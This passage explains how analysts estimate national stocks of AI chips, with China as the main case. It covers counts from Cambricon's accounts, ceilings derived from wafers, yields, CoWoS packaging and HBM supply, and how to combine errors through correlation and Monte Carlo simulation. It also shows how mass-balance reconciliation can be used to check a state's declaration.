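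The edge chip price is uncertain. Epoch AI derived it by assuming that all of the roughly 25,000 units Cambricon made in 2024 were Siyuan 590s and that everything else it sold was an edge chip, although some of those sales may have been older stock. But an error in this price could change the AI chip estimate only slightly. Even if Cambricon sold no edge chips in 2025, the number of AI chips could not exceed 117,436, less than 7% above the estimate.

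The revenue method would have been less accurate. In September 2025 the reported market price of a Siyuan 590 was 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing Cambricon's data center revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by that range gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, all below the figure derived from the annual report. Large customers probably paid less than the market price.

The number of units made is also more useful than the number sold for estimating a national stock, because the stock includes unsold chips. Cambricon made about 10,000 more units in 2025 than it sold. But at 0.26 H100e each, the Siyuan 590s it sold that year equal only about 29,000 H100e, or 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's domestic output. Huawei accounts for most of that output, and Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts' estimates for Huawei's chips.

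## From wafers, yields, packaging and memory to chip counts

When a designer's accounts can't be used to estimate its chip output, as with Huawei, an analyst can start from manufacturing supply. Every leading AI chip needs logic dies, packaging capacity and memory, so the supply of each limits how many chips can be made. The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the wafers and memory used to make a known number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip components does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD.

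### The three conversion formulas

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

memory = chips × memory per chip ÷ packaging yield

Packaging has its own wafers because TSMC builds the packages on 300 mm wafers too. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package's logic dies and memory are scrapped with it.

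The first formula assumes one logic die per chip. For a chip with two, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, the analyst halves the number of dies per wafer. The die yield still enters only once, because manufacturers test the dies first and package only those that work.

This example uses illustrative round numbers for a million chips resembling Nvidia's B200, each with two logic dies. A wafer that holds 60 dies has enough for 30 chips. With a die yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 95%, it produces 17.1 finished chips on average, so a million chips require about 58,000 logic wafers. If a packaging wafer holds 15 packages, 14.25 of them work on average, so the million chips require about 70,000 packaging wafers. At 192 GB of HBM per chip, they also require 202 million GB, of which 10 million GB is scrapped in packages that fail.

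To turn supply into chips, the analyst rearranges the formulas:

chips = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

chips = memory × packaging yield ÷ memory per chip

These three formulas give an actual count only if the analyst knows how much of the component went into AI chips. If the analyst knows only the total supply, each formula gives a ceiling, and the lowest of the three ceilings is the limit on production.

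Die yield adds much more uncertainty to a chip count than packaging yield does. For the established version of CoWoS, which TSMC uses for Google's and Amazon's chips among others, Epoch AI puts the packaging yield at 95% to 99%, a range that changes a count by only about 4%. A newer version for Blackwell started with lower yields, and Epoch AI still assumes a somewhat lower yield for it. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS yields were above 98% by May 2026. Die yields on advanced wafers typically range from 50% to 85%, which can change a count by a factor of 1.7, but they affect only the logic formula.

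Memory per chip is a published specification, so the memory formula has no comparable weak point for a single model. With several models, the chip count also depends on the mix. Before packaging losses, 100 million GB is enough for about 520,000 B200s or about 350,000 of the later B300s, which have 288 GB each.

### Why yield matters more for large dies

Suppose that defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimeter, and that a single defect ruins a die. A die of area A then has A × D defects on average, and the yield is the probability that it has none:

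yield = exp(−A × D)

Yield falls exponentially with die area because a die works only if every part of it is free of defects, so the probabilities for the parts multiply. If 60% of 4 cm² dies work, only 36% of 8 cm² dies from the same plant will work, because both 4 cm² halves must be free of defects.

The table applies the formula to two die sizes. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 6.65 cm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 4 cm², and Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield. The defect densities are illustrative and do not describe any particular plant.

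| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 6.65 cm² die | Yield of a 4 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.15 | 37% | 55% |
| 0.20 | 26% | 45% |

An analyst who knows only that the density lies in this range faces a 1.9-fold uncertainty for the larger die and a 1.5-fold uncertainty for the smaller one. For comparison, a plant with 0.08 defects per cm² would yield about 50% on an 8.5 cm² die, which is roughly the largest that manufacturers can make in one piece.

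Small dies also waste less of the wafer's round edge. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of usable radius r is:

dies per wafer = πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A)

Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, which leaves a usable radius r of 14.7 cm. The wafer then holds about 77 of the larger dies or 137 of the smaller ones. At 0.15 defects per cm², about 28 of the larger dies work, or 75 of the smaller ones. An analyst who knew a plant's wafer output exactly but mistook one die for the other would get the chip count wrong by a factor of more than 2.5.

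Real yields can be better than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers often sell dies with a few faulty cores switched off. Both effects help large dies most. An inspector who used the formula to estimate another country's maximum output could therefore underestimate it.

### Estimating the supply of logic wafers

TSMC does not publish how many wafers it ships from each process generation, or node, but it does publish each node's share of wafer revenue. TSMC (2026) reported that the 3 nm node accounted for 28% and the 5 nm node for 35% in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing a node's revenue by its price per wafer gives the number of wafers shipped.

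Epoch AI puts 3 nm revenue for that quarter at $8.01 billion, which is 28% of about $28.6 billion in wafer revenue. TSMC's total revenue was $33.73 billion because the company also earns money from other services. An analyst who mistakenly took 28% of the total would overstate the number of wafers by 18%.

At Epoch AI's central price of $20,000 per wafer, $8.01 billion corresponds to 400,000 wafers. Its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 364,000 and 471,000. To estimate the world total, Epoch AI divides by TSMC's share of advanced capacity, which it puts at 85% to 95%, and gets a central estimate of 445,000. If the price and the share are both too high or both too low, the world total could be anywhere from 383,000 to 554,000. Repeating the calculation for both nodes and all four quarters gives about 3.8 million advanced wafers worldwide in 2025.

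Epoch AI compared its 3 nm figures for TSMC with those of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Epoch AI's figures were higher in every quarter of 2025, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. These gaps are fairly small, but random errors would probably have made Epoch AI's figure lower in at least one quarter. Epoch AI suggests that the cause may be its fixed price, since the real average changes with the mix of customers and node versions. If SemiAnalysis is right, the average price was about $21,600 for the year and above the top of Epoch AI's range in the first quarter.

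Assuming a fixed price per wafer makes any price rise within a node look like extra wafers. The research firm TrendForce found that TSMC's sales rose 2% in the last quarter of 2025 while its shipments fell slightly, according to the news site Focus Taiwan. Some of that difference may come from a shift toward the more expensive 3 nm node, which the method handles correctly, but we can't tell how much from revenue alone. We can't tell from TSMC's total shipments either, because they combine all nodes. TSMC's annual report gives a total of 15.0 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers for 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes is 23% of that.

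The uncertainty over price now affects a much larger number of wafers. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's total revenue was $46.72 billion, and the 3 nm node brought in 33% of wafer revenue (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). If wafers still accounted for 85% of total revenue, TSMC shipped about 655,000 wafers at 3 nm if each sold for $20,000, or 596,000 if each sold for $22,000.

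### Estimating packaging capacity

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports of capacity at the end of each year. The reported capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI interpolates linearly between the year-end figures and adds up the monthly values.

Using the midpoints, capacity averaged about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 645,000 for the year. The low and high figures give 600,000 and 690,000, a range of about 7% either way. That range leaves out the error from assuming that capacity grew in a straight line. If capacity had stayed flat through June and then climbed to the same year-end figure, the total would have been about 548,000, or 15% lower.

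The year-end figures can also go out of date quickly. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarizes a report from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, gives an estimate of 130,000. Replacing Epoch AI's midpoint with that figure raises the estimated total supply for 2026 by 18%, from about 1.02 million wafers to 1.2 million. Figures for later years are even less certain. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes a forecast of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 to "market chatter".

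A count based on TSMC's capacity also misses packages that other companies make. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging firms are expanding and that Intel offers a competing technology called EMIB. If more packaging moves to these companies, a ceiling derived from TSMC's CoWoS capacity alone will become too low.

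### Estimating the supply of memory

For HBM, Epoch AI divides one supplier's revenue by that supplier's share of the market:

world HBM supply = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's market share

Micron's revenue and market share give an estimate of the world HBM market in spring 2025. The company's HBM revenue passed $1 billion in one fiscal quarter and grew by nearly 50% in the next, to roughly $1.5 billion. The research firm Counterpoint gave SK Hynix 64% of the market in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung 15%, which leaves 21% for Micron. Dividing $1.5 billion by 0.21 gives a world market of about $7.1 billion, 10% below Epoch AI's estimate of $7.9 billion for that quarter. Part of the gap is probably because the market was growing and Micron's fiscal quarter ended about a month before the calendar quarter.

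Dividing by a small share magnifies any error in it. In *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, 박 (2026) reports Counterpoint's HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron, which add up to 101% because of rounding. An error of half a percentage point in the share changes the estimated world total by about 3% if the analyst starts from Micron's revenue, but by only 1% if the analyst starts from SK Hynix's. However, SK Hynix's HBM revenue is harder to determine. Epoch AI infers it from the company's statements about HBM's share of its memory revenue, such as 40% for the last quarter of 2024, and an error of one percentage point in that figure changes the result by 2.5%.

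The method is also not fully independent, because Counterpoint needs its own estimate of the world market to calculate a market share. The division therefore partly recovers that estimate. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals, which it can compare with other sources. Micron estimated the 2025 market at about $35 billion, and Goldman Sachs estimated it at $36 billion.

All these figures are in dollars, and converting them into gigabytes requires a price. 李 reports in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座* that prices for HBM3E, the type of memory in the B300, were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that volume shipments of its successor, HBM4, had slipped. If the true average price is 10% below the one an analyst assumes, the same revenue represents 11% more memory, and the upper limit on the number of chips also rises by 11%.

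### Which component limits the count

The next table shows how many chips the world's total 2025 supply would have allowed, using the illustrative yields from the B200 example. In the second column of ceilings, each chip has 288 GB of memory, like the B300, and everything else is unchanged. The HBM price is an assumed $15 per GB.

| Component | World supply in 2025 | Ceiling at 192 GB per chip | Ceiling at 288 GB per chip |
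|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.8 million | 65 million | 65 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 9.2 million | 9.2 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | 11.5 million | 7.7 million |

The logic ceiling is too high to be useful. Packaging limits output of the chip with less memory, while memory limits output of the other. Actual production followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the four large American designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM was between 64% and 68% throughout 2024, but it reached 97% by the end of 2025 as production shifted to chips with more memory and American export controls cut off Chinese buyers.

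A component is tight when AI chip designers already use nearly all of the supply and cannot quickly get more, and slack when they can still increase their share. TSMC's advanced logic plants were busy in 2025, but Epoch AI points out that AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. To get more HBM and packaging, they mostly had to wait for new capacity.

Over the whole of 2025, the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM, 87% of CoWoS capacity and 10% of advanced logic wafers. Suppose an analyst estimates the AI portion by subtracting everyone else's use from the total supply, and knows everyone else's use exactly. Any error in the total then falls entirely on the AI portion:

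% error in AI portion = % error in supply ÷ AI share of supply

A 5% error in supply becomes an error in the AI portion of 5.6% for HBM, 5.7% for packaging and 50% for logic. For logic, that 5% is about 190,000 wafers, enough for more than 3 million chips like those in the example. By comparison, Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025. The other users' consumption wouldn't be known exactly either. Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined.

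The 10% for logic is uncertain. Another Epoch AI calculation produced the higher figure of 12% mentioned earlier, mainly because it assumes a longer lag between wafer and finished chip. It therefore compares the chips with an earlier, smaller supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. Both calculations imply that the four designers used roughly 400,000 wafers.

Logic had become scarce by September 2026, when TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm nodes and CoWoS were all in short supply (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Scarcity alone does not make logic a good basis for counting AI chips, because phone makers can also buy the wafers. AI's share of 3 nm wafers should rise as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to that node. If it reached 40%, a 5% error in supply would still produce a 12.5% error in the AI portion.

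These shares cannot confirm the revenue-based chip counts, because Epoch AI calculated the shares from those counts. Multiplying the 90% by the HBM supply just gives back the memory that the counts implied. A ceiling on the chip count avoids this circularity because it uses only the total HBM supply and the chip's specifications, but it cannot show how much of the supply went to other uses. The HBM not accounted for by the four designers' share in 2024, for example, needs separate investigation.

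Stockpiled components can also lift a single quarter's production above the ceiling. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions about the makeup of that inventory, about $1.4 billion of it was HBM for AI chips, equal to an eighth of the world's supply in the last quarter of 2025. An inspector therefore has to add the components in stock at the start of a period to that period's supply.

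Even a good ceiling for the whole world is of little use for estimating a single country's stock. A 5% error in the 2025 HBM supply equals the memory needed for about 385,000 B300-class chips, or nearly 1 million H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate of the stock inside China. The method is more useful for a country with its own supply chain, because the same percentage error applies to a much smaller supply. It still fails for chips that don't use the scarce component. Epoch AI expects about half of Huawei's 2026 output to use ordinary memory instead of HBM.

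## Combining the errors into one interval

An estimate of a national chip stock usually multiplies uncertain numbers, such as wafer counts and yields, and then adds up the results for different chips, years or supply routes. The error in the final figure depends on the size of each input's error and on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. Misjudging whether they do can make the interval several times too narrow.

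### The rules for products and sums

The standard rules for combining errors come from *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 100, 2008), the international guide to expressing uncertainty in measurement. JCGM is a joint committee of international standards and scientific bodies.

The rules use standard errors, so an analyst has to convert each range into a σ. For a 90% interval and a bell-shaped error, σ is the width divided by 3.29. Some published ranges have no stated probability. If every value inside such a range is equally likely and no value outside it is possible, JCGM divides the width by √12, or 3.46. Epoch AI treats its price ranges for AMD's chips this way. Its range for the MI300X, a competitor to the H100, is $10,000 to $15,000, so σ is about $1,440. Reading the same range as a 90% interval gives $1,520. The choice of divisor matters much less than whether the range was wide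 enough.

When an estimate multiplies or divides independent inputs, their relative variances add. A relative variance is the square of a relative error:

(σ ÷ total)² = (σ₁ ÷ x₁)² + (σ₂ ÷ x₂)² + …

Suppose the standard errors are 15% for a plant's wafer output, 20% for its die yield and 2% for its packaging yield. The relative error of the chip count is then √(15² + 20² + 2²), or 25%. Eliminating the packaging error would leave it at 25%, while halving the die yield error would reduce it to 18%. Because the formula squares the errors, the largest one or two account for nearly all of the result.

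When an estimate adds two inputs, their variances add, along with a term for the correlation between them:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

With more than two inputs, the variance of the sum has one 2ρσσ term for each pair. If two chip counts have standard errors of 30,000 and 40,000, the standard error of their sum is 50,000 when the errors are independent, about 61,000 when ρ is 0.5, 70,000 when ρ is 1, and 10,000 when ρ is −1.

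JCGM gives an example in which ignoring correlation understates the total error. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value has a standard error of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series to make 10,000 ohms. All ten share the same error, so the standard error of the total is 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms. An analyst who assumes one yield for ten batches of chips faces the same problem, with much larger errors.

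### How correlation affects a total over several quarters

Suppose a country produces the same number of chips in each of n quarters. Each quarterly estimate has a relative error s, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The sum rule then gives:

relative error of the total = s√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

The table applies this to quarterly estimates with a relative error of 20%.

| Number of quarters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
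|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| 8 | 7% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
| 16 | 5% | 11% | 15% | 20% |

For a two-year total of 1 million chips, the 90% interval is about ±116,000 chips if the quarterly errors are independent, ±247,000 if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.5, and ±329,000 if ρ is 1. Each quarter's estimate is equally uncertain in all three cases.

If the errors are independent, the relative error keeps falling as the analyst adds quarters. With any positive correlation, it can't fall below s√ρ, however many quarters are added. For ρ = 0.5 that limit is 14%, and the error is already close to it after eight quarters. Reducing it much further requires better information about the shared error.

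Actual output varies from quarter to quarter, but this changes the combined error only slightly. If output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the later quarters carry more weight, and the eight-quarter error for ρ = 0 rises from 7% to about 8%.

### Where correlation comes from

Errors are most often correlated because an analyst uses the same assumption more than once. Epoch AI gives a single range of $22,000 to $30,000 for the average price of an H100 or H200 in 2025. If the true average was near the top of that range all year, a count based on the midpoint will be too high in every quarter. Using a single assumed die yield has the same effect on estimates from wafers.

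Two inputs can also be correlated because an analyst derives one from the other. Epoch AI estimates the price of Nvidia's GB300 by adding a premium of 10% to 20% to its GB200 range of $33,000 to $42,000. It assumes that the error in the premium is unrelated to the error in the GB200 price, and gets a range of $38,000 to $49,000. Most of the uncertainty about the GB300 price therefore comes from the GB200 price, and with these ranges the correlation between the two prices is about 0.94. An analyst who copied both ranges into a new model and treated them as independent would leave out this correlation.

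Relying on one analyst has a similar effect across a whole estimate. ChinaTalk takes its figures for legal imports and Huawei's output from Epoch AI, along with the factor for converting Nvidia's B200 into H100e. It takes its 2024 smuggling figure from the think tank CNAS (2025), which extrapolated from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a separate estimate of smuggling, reuses some of CNAS's assumptions about how many vendors sell smuggled chips and how many each sells. If those assumptions are too high, both smuggling estimates will tend to be too high, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

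Errors in estimated shares of a fixed total are negatively correlated. When Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among the large cloud companies, the shares have to match Nvidia's statements about the companies' combined share of revenue. Epoch considers a 15% share for Amazon or Google unlikely, partly because it would leave Microsoft and Meta with less than their spending suggests.

Estimates for two countries that share the world's chips are negatively correlated too, but not perfectly if the world total is itself uncertain. Suppose the world total is 20 million H100e with a σ of 1 million, or 5%. One country holds 70% and everyone else holds 30%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points on the split. The first country then has 14 million H100e with a relative error of about 9%, and the rest have 6 million with a relative error of 17%, so both estimates are less certain than the total.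 Their errors have a correlation of about −0.6. Ignoring this correlation when adding the two estimates would give a σ of 1.6 million for the world total instead of 1 million.

### Large, lopsided errors and Monte Carlo simulation

The simple rules work well for small errors. In a supplement to the guide, JCGM (2008) warns that they can mislead when an input's error is lopsided, when a single error that doesn't follow a bell curve dominates, or when the error is about as large as the estimate. For a sum, the formula still gives the correct σ, but converting it into a 90% interval assumes a bell curve. For a product, even the σ is approximate.

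Estimates of smuggling meet all three conditions. One way to estimate the number of chips smuggled into China is to multiply the number of vendors by sales per vendor. For 2024, Epoch AI follows CNAS in using a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors. Its 95% interval for sales per vendor is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If both inputs follow a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail and can't go below zero, their relative errors are about 44% and 140%. The product rule combines these into 146%. With a mean of 221,000 chips, the bell-curve interval would run from −310,000 to 750,000.

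A negative number of smuggled chips is impossible, so the method has failed. Taking logarithms fixes the problem here, because it turns the product into a sum and the logarithm of a lognormal quantity follows a bell curve. Adding the variances of the logarithms and converting back gives a 90% interval of about 19,000 to 746,000 chips. This is close to the CNAS interval that ChinaTalk quotes, 17,500 to 780,000. The median is about 118,000, a little over half the mean, because a few very high possible values pull the mean up.

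Nearly every national estimate mixes products and sums, which Monte Carlo simulation can handle but logarithms can't. The analyst assigns each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates one possible total, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of these totals as the ends of its 90% interval and the median as its central estimate. Analysts can choose a different interval when the totals are lopsided, such as the shortest one that contains 90% of them, and should say which one they used.

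Simulation also avoids the mistake of adding medians when the errors are skewed. The median estimates of smuggled chips are 136,000 for 2024, from CNAS, and 216,000 for 2025, from ChinaTalk, which add up to 352,000. When Epoch AI combined the two years, it got a higher median, 378,000, because the errors are skewed toward high values. Its 90% interval for the two years was 191,000 to 1,012,000. Adding the low ends and the high ends would have given a wider interval, 140,000 to 1,160,000.

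The number of simulation draws is rarely a problem. With 10,000 draws, the simulated 95th percentile will nearly always lie between the true 94.5th and 95.5th percentiles. ChinaTalk used 200,000 draws for its smuggling estimate, which makes sampling error negligible but does not reduce errors in the inputs. After reports that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly arranged to divert $2.6 billion of Nvidia hardware to China, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound in its model, and the median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

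A simulation doesn't account for correlation unless the analyst builds it in. If the program draws a new yield for every quarter, it treats the quarterly yields as independent, and their errors will largely cancel. If it draws one yield and uses it for every quarter, the errors are perfectly correlated. Partial correlation requires combining one draw shared by all quarters with a separate draw for each quarter.

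Epoch AI's smuggling model includes a shared draw of this kind. It divides 2025 into three periods, before, during and after the American ban on Nvidia's H20, because the ban gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to smuggle. If the three periods were equal in size and had independent errors, the split alone would reduce the relative error for the year by 42%. Epoch AI noticed that independent draws made 2025 look artificially more certain than 2024, which its model treats as a single period.

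To correct this, the model also draws one random multiplier for each simulated version of 2025 and applies it to all three periods, so a multiplier of 2 doubles smuggling before, during and after the ban. The multiplier is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and lies between about 0.44 and 2.3 in 90% of the draws. Epoch AI did not measure how smuggling varies to get the value of 0.5, but chose it because it judged that the spread for 2025 should match the spread for 2024.

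Epoch AI's model combines a shock that affects the whole market with variation between individual vendors. Epoch AI considers the range unrealistically wide if the model draws one average sales figure for all vendors, and unrealistically narrow if it draws a separate figure for each. Separate errors partly cancel out, so with 75 vendors a relative error of 140% would shrink to 16%.

### A narrower interval for China

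ChinaTalk gives a 90% range for each of the four entries in its count of Chinese computing power, and a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total. The four low ends add up to 1.75 million and the four high ends to 4.82 million. Apart from rounding, the published range is therefore what full correlation would produce, with all four entries low together or high together. The article doesn't explain how ChinaTalk combined the ranges, so the match doesn't prove that it assumed full correlation.

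If the four errors are independent, the range should be narrower. The distances from the central estimates to the ends of the ranges then combine like standard errors, as the square root of the sum of their squares. In thousands of H100e, the calculation is:

below the estimate: √(344² + 65² + 259² + 426²) = 609

above the estimate: √(196² + 110² + 893² + 774²) = 1,203

Combining the errors as if they were independent gives an interval of about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e around a central estimate of 2.84 million. This is two-fifths narrower than the published interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the errors really were independent, the published interval would be closer to a 99% interval than a 90% interval.

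Treating the two sides separately is a shortcut that may be inaccurate because the smuggling range is so lopsided. As a rough check, fitting lognormal curves to the ranges for smuggled chips and rented computing gives an interval of about 2.3 to 4.1 million and raises the median to about 2.9 million. The shortcut is good enough here because the uncertainty about correlation matters much more than the error it introduces.

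The same squares provide an error budget, which shows how much each entry contributes to the variance of the total. The table gives separate budgets for the upper and lower sides, assuming independent errors.

| Entry | Distance to high end (H100e) | Share of upper variance | Distance to low end (H100e) | Share of lower variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled imports | 893,000 | 55% | 258,500 | 18% |
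| Computing rented abroad | 774,000 | 41% | 426,000 | 49% |
| Domestic output | 196,000 | 3% | 344,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 110,000 | 1% | 65,000 | 1% |
| **Combined** | **1,203,000** | **100%** | **609,000** | **100%** |

Smuggling and rented computing account for 96% of the variance on the upper side of the interval, which is the side that matters to anyone worried that China has more computing power than the estimate suggests. Exact figures for domestic output and legal imports would lower the top of the interval by only about 20,000 H100e. On the lower side, domestic output accounts for about a third of the variance, mainly because ChinaTalk's range for it extends much further down than up.

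A national stock excludes computing rented abroad, which makes the error budget even more lopsided. If the errors are independent, the interval for the stock inside China is about 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e, and smuggling accounts for 94% of the upper variance. Auditing every Chinese chip plant would therefore do little to narrow the upper end of the interval.

These percentages apply only if the errors are independent. When errors are correlated, part of the variance comes from pairs of entries, and there is no unique way to divide that part between the two entries in each pair. With full correlation, these paired terms make up 63% of the upper variance. It is then simpler to compare the distances themselves, which lowers smuggling's share of the upper side to 45%.

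An error budget can also leave out errors that nobody thought of. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes test for this by comparing the error they calculated with the scatter in repeated measurements. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, describe a method of measuring uranium enrichment. Some calculations put its random error at about 1% or less, but comparisons of actual measurements on drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%. An estimate of a national chip stock has more steps, and analysts can almost never repeat the measurement.

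JCGM advises against confusing an evaluation of uncertainty with a safety limit, which is a reason not to keep ChinaTalk's wider range as a safety margin. If an analyst wants a margin for unknown errors, it should appear as a separate entry in the budget so that readers can tell how much of the interval comes from evidence and how much from caution.

### Choosing a correlation without data

Nobody has enough past estimates of chip stocks with known true values to calculate these correlations. It is often best to make them unnecessary by treating each shared source of error as a separate input. JCGM gives the example of two measurements that depend on the same thermometer. If the thermometer's error is a separate input, the remaining errors can be independent. A chip analyst can likewise enter a yield, a price or an H100e conversion factor once and use it throughout the estimate.

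Nuclear safeguards statistics separate errors in a similar way. Burr and colleagues describe a model in which each measurement has its own random error and a systematic error shared by all measurements from the same inspection period. Recalibrating the instruments between periods changes the systematic error, so it doesn't carry over from one period to the next. Chip estimates have no regular equivalent of recalibration, so a mistaken price or yield can stay in an estimate until a company publishes a figure that exposes it.

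Splitting an error into shared and separate parts also yields a value for ρ:

ρ = shared variance ÷ (shared variance + separate variance)

If an analyst thinks the assumed price for a year could be wrong by 15%, and that each quarter's price could differ from the year's average by another 10%, the correlation between the quarters' price errors is 15² ÷ (15² + 10²), or about 0.7. The two percentages are guesses, but the analyst may know something about prices, whereas few people can judge whether a correlation should be 0.4 or 0.7.

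There is little reason to expect the errors in ChinaTalk's four entries to be fully correlated. The count of H20s comes mostly from Nvidia's accounts, so an error in it has no obvious connection with an error in the estimated size of a data center in Johor. The estimates of legal imports and Huawei's output both come from Epoch AI, but they rest on different evidence, since Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from outside analysts' figures.

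The correlation between the errors in smuggling and rented computing matters most, and even its sign is unclear. If investigators generally miss much of what Chinese companies do abroad, both entries will be too low, which makes ρ positive. But a server delivered to Malaysia may stay there for a Chinese company to rent or may end up in China. An analyst who wrongly assumes it stayed will overstate rented computing and understate smuggling, which makes ρ negative. With ρ at zero for all other pairs, the interval for the total is about 2.1 to 4.3 million H100e if ρ is 0.5 for this pair and about 2.3 to 3.7 million if it is −0.5.

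Not every set of correlations is possible. Two errors can have a correlation of −1, but three can't all have a correlation of −1 with one another. If every pair of n errors has the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1 ÷ (n − 1), which is −0.33 for four errors. Below that, the formula for the total would give a negative variance. Simulation software may reject such a set or silently adjust it, so it is safer to model the shared causes than to fill in a table of correlations by hand.

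When the evidence isn't enough to determine the correlation ρ, the analyst should report the result for several values of it. The next table does this for ChinaTalk's figures, using the same ρ for every pair of entries.

| Correlation | Stock inside China (million H100e) | Total with rented computing (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1.38 to 2.74 | 2.23 to 4.04 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.25 to 2.89 | 1.96 to 4.48 |
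| ρ = 1 | 1.15 to 3.02 | 1.75 to 4.82 |

The choice of ρ moves the top of the interval by about 780,000 H100e for the total but by only about 280,000 for the stock inside China. Correlation matters most when several errors are of similar size. Inside China, the smuggling error is much larger than the other two, so its correlation with them has little effect.

Reporting only the widest interval is cautious for some uses of the estimate but not for others. A wide interval makes a false accusation against an honest state less likely, but it also makes a false declaration harder to expose. If China declared a stock of 1.3 million H100e, the declaration would lie outside the interval for ρ = 0 but inside the one for ρ = 0.5. Inspectors who saw only one of those intervals would not know that their conclusion depended on the assumed correlation.

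## Reconciling the streams and reading what is left over

An analyst can estimate the same output of AI chips in three ways: from the supply of logic dies, of memory and of packaging capacity. The estimates will differ because each has its own errors. Chemical engineers have a similar problem with flow meters. What enters a tank should equal what leaves it plus any change in the amount stored, but the readings never quite agree. Engineers use data reconciliation, which adjusts all the readings until they balance and changes the least certain ones most. They then test whether the adjustments are too large to be due to chance.

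The method goes back to a 1961 paper by Kuehn and Davidson, according to Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation*. Oil companies were early users. Narasimhan and Jordache's *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection* (1999) is a standard textbook on the method.

### Closing a mass balance

Reconciliation looks for adjusted values that satisfy the balance and make this sum as small as possible:

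sum of ((measured value − adjusted value) ÷ σ)²

Dividing by σ means that moving a precise figure adds much more to the sum than moving an uncertain one by the same amount. If the errors are independent and there is only one balance, each figure absorbs part of the residual in proportion to its variance:

adjustment = residual × σ² ÷ (sum of all the σ²)

The table applies this to the country from the first section, which seemed to be 150,000 chips short at the end of the year. The standard errors are invented.

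| Term | Estimate | σ | Adjustment | Reconciled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | −37,500 | 962,500 |
| Chips made or imported | 400,000 | 70,000 | −73,500 | 326,500 |
| Chips scrapped or exported | 50,000 | 10,000 | +1,500 | 51,500 |
| Closing stock | 1,200,000 | 50,000 | +37,500 | 1,237,500 |

The balance now closes within its uncertainty. The residual has a σ of 100,000 chips, so a gap of 150,000 is 1.5σ, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time.

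But the calculation assumes that all the errors are random. If the state had hidden 150,000 chips, the true closing stock would be 1,350,000, and the reconciled figure would still be 112,500 too low. The analyst would have closed the gap mainly by cutting a correct estimate of production and imports by 18%. Engineers call a large measurement mistake, or a leak that the balance leaves out, a gross error. Greg Stanley and Associates warn that an undetected gross error can make the reconciled values worse than the raw data. An analyst should therefore test the residual before adjusting anything, and publish it alongside the reconciled figures.

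### Three estimates of one output

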